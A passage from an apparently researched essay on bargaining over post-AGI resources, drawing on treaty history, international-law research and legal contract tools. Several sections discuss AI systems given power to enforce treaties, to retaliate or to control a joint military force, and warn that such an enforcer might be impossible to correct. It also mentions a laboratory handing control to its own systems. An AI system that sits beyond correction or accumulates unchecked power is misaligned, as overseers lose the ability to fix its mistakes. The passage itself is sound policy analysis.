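- Separate rules could stop owners from using their resources for serious harm, such as building weapons.

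Voiding is the hardest to apply fairly, because the losing side of any bet will have an incentive to argue that the bet was misconceived. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or through certain mistakes, but not simply because they judged badly. Moorhouse would allow wider grounds, but widening them makes the deal less reliable.

A cap is simpler and may sacrifice less than it seems to. Moorhouse suggests it for individuals, but his model of the two powers shows the effect. Suppose each government promised to give the other only 10% of its 10,000 units if it won. The winner would keep 9,000 and the loser would have 1,001. At even odds, this deal is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for an unrestricted race. The leading side would accept these terms until its chance of winning reached about 98%. It would also be less tempted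 to break its promise later, because doing so would gain it 1,000 units instead of 5,000.

### Enforcement once one side leads

Even a modest promise between great powers needs a means of enforcement. Sanctions and a bad reputation will not deter a government that can already overpower everyone. Moorhouse's simplest answer is for both sides to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations before either becomes dominant. This works only if each side can see what the other is building, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

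Arms control is a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles by satellite, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. But a government could perhaps hide progress in AI far more easily than a missile silo.

Moorhouse also considers new enforcement methods that advanced AI might make possible. Each side could hand some decisions to an AI system designed to retaliate in proportion to any violation, or to damage its own country's assets if its government broke the terms. The two powers could also build a joint military force under AI systems bound to enforce the agreement. He is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. The difficulty is that the parties would need the system in place before one of them pulled ahead, when the technology would be new and they would have the least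 reason to trust it.

Individuals can rely on courts to enforce only some deals. If governments auctioned the rights to stars, two people could bet now by placing money with a neutral party, and the winner could use it to bid later. Auctioning stars is less fanciful than it sounds, since people treated the first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies as a joke, but the first such American auction raised more than $600 million. If a government instead gave every citizen an equal claim to some stars, today's money would become a tiny part of their wealth. A worthwhile bet would have to include the future windfall, and common-law courts generally do not enforce promises of income from a contract that does not yet exist.

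### Staged terms and the race to renegotiate

A shorter agreement would reduce the damage from a bad bargain. Moorhouse suggests that the first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. He cites the Antarctic Treaty's thirty-year review clause as a precedent.

He recognises that a deadline can also restart the competition it was meant to prevent. Each side would want to be as strong as possible when the talks began, so it might start racing years earlier, and the first deal could collapse. If one side had pulled ahead by the time of the talks, the new terms would favour it, and the other would lose much of the insurance that made an early deal worthwhile.

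Staged terms therefore suit questions the parties expect to learn more about, such as how to use a distant asteroid belt, better than they suit the basic balance of power. Two governments could settle minimum shares permanently and leave only the uses open to renegotiation. This would keep the insurance and allow them to correct mistakes, though they would still need to enforce the shares.

### A joint AI, or only the principles of exchange

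Moorhouse posted a summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username finm (2026), and several readers proposed different bargains. One of them, OscarD, feared that dividing the universe into an American and a Chinese camp would lead to wars, threats and wasteful competition. He would prefer the two countries to build one superintelligent AI together. Each would have influence in its "moral parliament", a way of making decisions in which representatives of different moral outlooks hold seats and bargain.

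In OscarD's more ambitious version, the two governments would agree on a process of moral learning for the AI and let it reach its own conclusions. Each might accept because it believes a fair process would vindicate its own outlook. Spain and Portugal also agreed in 1494 partly because each expected to come out ahead. A joint AI would solve much of the enforcement problem, since neither country would have a separate system to cheat with. But an error in the design of that single system would affect both countries and everyone else. Michael Dickens replied that governments able to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe.

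Owen Cotton-Barratt questioned whether anyone now can write sensible terms. He suggested that if the parties trust future decision-makers to void a bad deal, they could also trust them to decide all its terms. The parties would agree only on general principles of exchange and let wiser successors apply them fairly. He expected wise deals to look quite different from anything in finm's proposal.

His suggestion avoids locking today's mistakes into detailed rules, but it requires great trust in whoever interprets the principles. The Moon Agreement's promise of "equitable sharing" had no such interpreter, and the states best able to mine the Moon did not join. A power that expects to lead would have a similar reason to avoid vague promises, and a weaker power could not know what it had been promised.

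### The Treaty of Tordesillas as a warning

The essay *carving up the future* draws a lesson from the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed only fifteen months after Columbus's return. It warns that powerful groups could make equally ignorant decisions about the long-term future during rapid AI progress, perhaps in fifteen days. They might come in a treaty, in a company's rules for its AI, or when a laboratory hands control to its own systems.

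Spain and Portugal drew their lines knowing little about what they were dividing, just as anyone dividing the future before advanced AI would. But they ignored the lines when it suited them and eventually abandoned them, because only their own interests held them to the bargain. If AI systems could enforce a treaty indefinitely, as Moorhouse hopes and MacAskill fears, a line drawn in ignorance might be impossible to abandon.

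The essay recommends drafting principles in public now, so that negotiators short of time can borrow from them. The drafts would include a minimum set of outcomes to rule out, even while people disagree about what to aim for. The essay's examples are immortal sadistic dictators, people forced to live forever, a stagnant monoculture everywhere, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

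Negotiators could adopt such a floor whether they then divided the future or waited. Agreement would probably be easiest on the first example and hardest on the monoculture, because a religion that hopes to convert everyone may see universal agreement as success. Even this minimum would require an early and lasting commitment. The author admits that some of the examples may be less obvious than they seem, so the floor's drafters would still need to decide who could change it.

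## How far treaties between states can guide a division among value systems

Moorhouse's case for staged agreements and the warning in *carving up the future* each draw on a single treaty between states. Such a treaty is a good guide to the long-term future only if it is typical of its kind and value systems would respond to it much as states do.

### Why the famous treaties are a poor sample

Only about a dozen well-known agreements have dealt with unsettled territory, and they are not a random sample, because people write about treaties that were dramatic or that still exist. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, calls the best-known international agreements "just the tip of the iceberg" and puts the number of agreements and updates in force at almost 200,000.

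The arrangements that have lasted mostly cover places that were expensive to exploit. Nobody has yet made a profit from mining Antarctica, the Moon or the deep seabed, whereas Oregon, which families could reach by wagon, went from joint use to partition in 28 years. High costs may explain much of the durability that commentators credit to good drafting.

Antarctica's long calm reveals little about how well Article IV was drafted, because where nobody can afford to exploit a territory, even a badly drafted freeze is likely to last. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in such a place a well-drafted freeze has a 95% chance of lasting sixty years and a badly drafted one has a 90% chance. Learning that a freeze lasted would then multiply the odds that it was well drafted by 95/90, or about 1.06. Where exploitation is cheap, the chances might be 60% and 20%, and learning that the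 freeze lasted would triple those odds.

A fair sample would begin with territories instead of treaties. It would include every place that two or more states wanted before any of them had settled it, even if their talks failed or never took place. It would also include obscure arrangements, such as the one for Sakhalin, which Russia and Japan left undivided in 1855. Both sent settlers, Russia sent more, and in 1875 Japan gave up the island in exchange for the rest of the Kuril chain. That resembles Oregon, but equal sharing lasted longer in another case. In 1922 Britain drew a neutral zone between Kuwait and what became Saudi Arabia, with equal rights for both until they agreed otherwise. American companies found oil there in 1953. The two governments divided the land in the 1960s but went on sharing the oil equally, although a quarrel later stopped production for several years.

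Since the question concerns value systems, the sample should also cover settlements between religions. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let the princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. This is closer to a division among value systems than anything that happened in Antarctica.

### Koremenos's random sample

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004. They deal with other subjects, namely economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team of researchers recorded the terms of each agreement, and another separately judged what problems the states had faced, so that neither judgement would influence the other.

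Most of the agreements let a state withdraw or use an escape clause, which allows it to set aside an obligation in special circumstances without leaving. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, counts how many have each kind of clause.

| Feature | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| High uncertainty about the agreement's consequences | 60% |
| Limited duration | More than half |
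| Withdrawal terms | 70% |
| Escape clause | 19% |
| No limited duration, withdrawal terms or escape clause | About 6% (13 agreements) |

Over 80% of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. States often follow one fixed-term agreement with another, so an end date may lead to renegotiation instead of a break. The Treaty of Tordesillas, which both crowns meant to last forever and swore not to escape, would have been among the rigid 6%.

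Koremenos's main finding is that states were more likely to set an end date when uncertainty was high. Her researchers rated uncertainty as high if later shocks could greatly change who gained from an agreement, or if nobody could be sure how it would work in practice. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also found end dates more common when states were more averse to risk, and less common when such terms cost more. In her 2016 book, she argues that under high uncertainty, states often will not sign at all without an end date.

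Coffee is her clearest example. In 1962 exporting countries agreed on quotas to steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries, whose harvests were growing fast, wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas were temporary. Agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983 changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that period.

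Governments have set end dates when the stakes were much higher. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed with non-nuclear states over how long the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should last. They settled on 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. An end date can also speed up bargaining. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate, which fits the theory that parties hold out longer when they must live with the result longer. By that theory, parties negotiating a permanent division of the future would have the strongest reason to hold out.

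These findings seem to conflict with Moorhouse's argument that uncertainty about who will win is a reason to make a lasting deal early. The coffee negotiations suggest that he is right when neither side knows whose position will improve, because a permanent split then appeals to both. The African exporters were fairly confident that theirs would improve, so they wanted a short agreement, as a leading AI power might.

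### What the sample cannot show

The research shows what governments write into treaties, not whether those terms work. Koremenos (2009) explains in *The Continent of International Law* that her researchers relied on the texts because trying to establish what negotiators "really meant" would never end. They did not measure whether states complied. The sample also leaves out informal deals and talks that collapsed. If some of those talks failed because the proposed agreement had no end date, a sample of agreements that took effect cannot show it. Koremenos discusses this problem in an appendix.

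Her sample includes no treaties on territory or boundaries, which governments seem to treat differently. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but not if the treaty establishes a boundary, because states want borders to be stable. End dates are common in trade agreements, but this is therefore weak evidence that they would suit a division of land or stars.

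These treaties differ most from a division among value systems in their stakes. Koremenos deliberately gives a two-page agreement on fighting locusts the same weight as the treaty behind the International Monetary Fund. That makes sense for learning how states usually cooperate, but a single division of the future would be far from usual. Her sample includes most of the major arms control agreements, but a state that did badly under one of these treaties normally survived to bargain again. Brazil lost about a fifth of its coffee quota and remained a major power in the trade. The loser in Moorhouse's model keeps almost nothing, so an end date would do little to protect it, because it would have little to bargain with when the agreement expired.

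### O'Keefe's legal tools for an unknown future

Lawyers face a smaller version of the same difficulty whenever a contract outlasts the conditions in which the parties signed it. In one American case, a business had rented a neon sign, and wartime rules then banned lighting it at night. In 2019 O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, used such cases to ask how agreements made before advanced AI could survive its arrival. Cullen O'Keefe, then a law student at Harvard, distinguished three ways in which the parties may not know the future:

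- It is *uncertain* if they know the possible outcomes but not which will occur, as when someone tosses a coin.
- It is *indeterminate* if they cannot list the possible outcomes, as when someone draws a die from a bag without knowing how many sides it has.
- It is *unfamiliar* if they have no experience of what is coming, even if they know what it is. O'Keefe's example is a traveller who knows he is going to Uzbekistan but has never been there.

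Uncertainty alone is fairly easy to handle when there are few possible outcomes, because the parties can write separate terms for each. Moorhouse's deal between two great powers is an example, since one or the other will win. A division among value systems would face all three conditions. Nobody can list the uses that future technology will allow or the moral views that people will hold by then.

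O'Keefe surveys five legal tools. He offers them for turbulent conditions in general and does not pair them with the three conditions.

| Tool | Example from ordinary law | Difficulty in dividing the future |
|---|---|---|
| Option | A buyer pays $100 to keep an offer of land at $5,000 open for thirty days | The holder can only accept or refuse terms that the parties wrote earlier |
| Release when circumstances change | A builder need not finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down | Courts rarely grant it, and treaty law excludes boundaries |
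| Broad standard | A distributor promises its "best efforts" to sell beer | A judge needs some accepted practice to measure the efforts against |
| Renegotiation | Qatar's model oil contract calls for new talks if later laws upset its financial balance | The stronger side can refuse to agree |
| Third-party decision | An expert, a standing board or an arbitrator settles a dispute | The loser still has to obey |

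Of these tools, an option helps when the parties can already describe the choice they will face. Release and renegotiation can deal with events that nobody listed, but release is hard to obtain. In O'Keefe's example, a shipowner must still deliver wheat to Iran at the agreed price after war closes the Suez Canal, even though the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000.

Broad standards work less well in an unfamiliar world. An American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because publishing has customs that a judge can consult. Another court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it had nothing to measure those efforts against. A promise of "a fair share of the galaxy" would be closer to the second case. A third party who can see the later world has the best chance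 of applying such a phrase sensibly. O'Keefe's sources recommend choosing a body that will appoint an expert, rather than naming one years ahead who may die or retire before being needed.

O'Keefe mainly advises the parties to agree now to be bound by some later decisions, within limits they also set now. Two value systems might fix their minimum shares at once and let a future panel decide how to measure a share. If one side has become much stronger by the time of a renegotiation, he suggests making it pay heavily if the talks fail. Somebody would have to collect that payment, which a court can do in business, but no court could make Portugal appear before the pope over Colonia. O'Keefe leaves aside how legal arrangements fared in earlier periods of upheaval, so his advice rests mainly on commerce in stable countries.

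### Who would sign for a value system

A treaty needs someone to sign it and someone to enforce it. The king of Portugal could punish a captain for crossing the agreed line. Utilitarianism has no official body to negotiate on its behalf, and no utilitarian can commit the others to an agreement.

The best reply is that value systems can act through people and institutions that own things. The princes of 1555 signed for their own lands, and nobody had to negotiate on behalf of Lutheranism. Individuals could likewise trade only their own future resources. This avoids the problem of representation but creates a free-rider problem. If one person makes a deal that gives her moral view more influence, everyone who shares the view benefits without giving anything up. Moorhouse points out that many like-minded people could gain by acting together, but that any of them might hold out for better terms.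 Churches and charities can partly overcome this because they have members, money and officers. Value systems without such organizations would probably end up with less than a share proportional to their number of supporters.

### Objections to another side's share

Spain cared much more about where Portugal's colonies ended than about how Portugal ran them. States sometimes object to conduct elsewhere, as Britain did when its navy stopped other countries' slave ships, but such objections are not usually why they want territory. For many value systems, conduct elsewhere would be the main concern. Someone who considers animal farming a terrible wrong would not be much satisfied with owning half a galaxy if the other half were full of farms.

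Suppose each of two value systems rates a unit of territory at 1 if it is used in its own way and at −k if it is used in the other's way. Under an even division, each rates the result per unit of territory at

½ × 1 − ½ × k = (1 − k)/2

Suppose both also rate a compromise use at c. Both would then prefer using the whole territory that way to dividing it if c is greater than (1 − k)/2. If neither minds what the other does, k is 0 and the compromise must be worth more than 0.5. If k is 0.5, it must be worth more than 0.25. If each finds the other's use as bad as its own is good, k is 1 and any compromise worth more than 0 is better than dividing the territory. In the example from Kaczmarek and his co-authors, the donor who did better to buy mosquito nets was in much the same position.

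Defenders of division can answer that the two sides could divide the territory and then trade. One side may lose little by giving up what the other most abhors, for instance by growing meat without animals. Both would then do better than under a strict division or a single compromise. But if people can win concessions by stopping something offensive, some will start doing it for that reason. Moorhouse suggests that the first deal could cover only ownership. This would make it simpler to write, but it would leave out what many of the parties care about most.

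### Adherents who change their minds

A state normally stays bound by its treaties when its government changes. It is less clear what should happen to a religion's share if half its members leave. If the share follows the people, each side has a reason to convert the other's members. If it stays with the doctrine, it may eventually serve a cause that nobody believes in.

The treaties that divided Germany by religion had to deal with rulers who later converted. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, a Catholic archbishop who became a Protestant was supposed to give up his lands. When the Archbishop of Cologne converted in 1582 and tried to keep his, Catholics and Protestants fought a war over them. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 dealt with conversions better. For most of the Empire, it fixed church property and public worship as they had stood in 1624, so a prince could no longer change his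 subjects' religion by changing his own. When the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish throne, Saxony stayed Lutheran.

That was a successful freeze, but it kept the peace by making belief matter less to the division. People who want time for moral reflection want belief to matter more, and charity law offers them a better model. The Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery, and the United States abolished slavery before his trustees had spent it. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money to helping freed people. A future court could similarly change how a value system's share is used. This would be easy when a goal has been achieved, as in Jackson's case, and much harder when its former supporters have come to think it wrong.

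### Claimants who do not yet exist

The treaty of 1494 left out the peoples of the Americas, but they were alive and could fight back. Most of the people a division of the future will affect have not been born. Some claimants may be AI systems, and nobody knows whether those will have interests or how to count them. Giving every mind an equal share would reward whoever made the most copies. If 9 billion people and 81 billion copies of one AI system each received an equal share of the stars, the owner of the copies would control 90% of the shares.

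Negotiators could set aside a reserve for latecomers. The present parties would lose little on Moorhouse's logarithmic scale, where giving up a fifth of 5,000 units lowers the value of their holdings by less than 3%. But the deep-sea areas reserved for poor countries show that a reserve is worth little to those who cannot use or defend it. Its trustees would also have to decide who counted as a claimant, and they would start with today's moral views. A reserve is still better for latecomers than a complete division, because it leaves something for them to claim once they are identified.

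### Terms that AI enforces

Governments that regretted a treaty, as Spain and Portugal did, have usually been able to stop obeying it. This has made treaties unreliable, but it has also limited the damage from bad ones. Enforcement by AI could make treaties reliable, but it could also remove that limit on the damage.

Suppose the parties have a one-in-ten chance each decade of escaping from a mistaken term. On average it will last a century. If AI enforcement cuts the chance to one in a thousand, the average becomes 10,000 years. Good terms would last longer too, so the case for strict enforcement depends on how likely the terms are to be good. If a sound division brings a benefit b each year, a mistaken one does harm h, and the chance that it is sound is s, making it last longer helps on average only if

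s > h / (b + h)

If a mistaken division would do four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the parties should be more than 80% confident in a division before they make it hard to undo. Few negotiators could have claimed that much confidence in 1494, or about the value of the seabed in 1982.

Supporters of AI enforcement can reply that the parties need not make the shares rigid. They could have the AI enforce an end date, a review or an arbitrator's ruling, which past treaties often failed to do. Such an AI could have made Portugal attend the arbitration over Colonia, for example. This is a strong reply, because that kind of enforcement would give the weaker side some protection when the terms came up for review.

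It also makes the power to change the terms extremely valuable. Moorhouse notes that any world police strong enough to enforce a treaty between great powers would be the greatest prize for anyone able to capture it, and he hopes that a jointly designed AI could be made tamper-proof. But a tamper-proof enforcer may also be impossible to correct. Before seeing the world it would govern, its designers would have to specify which attempts to change it were legitimate.
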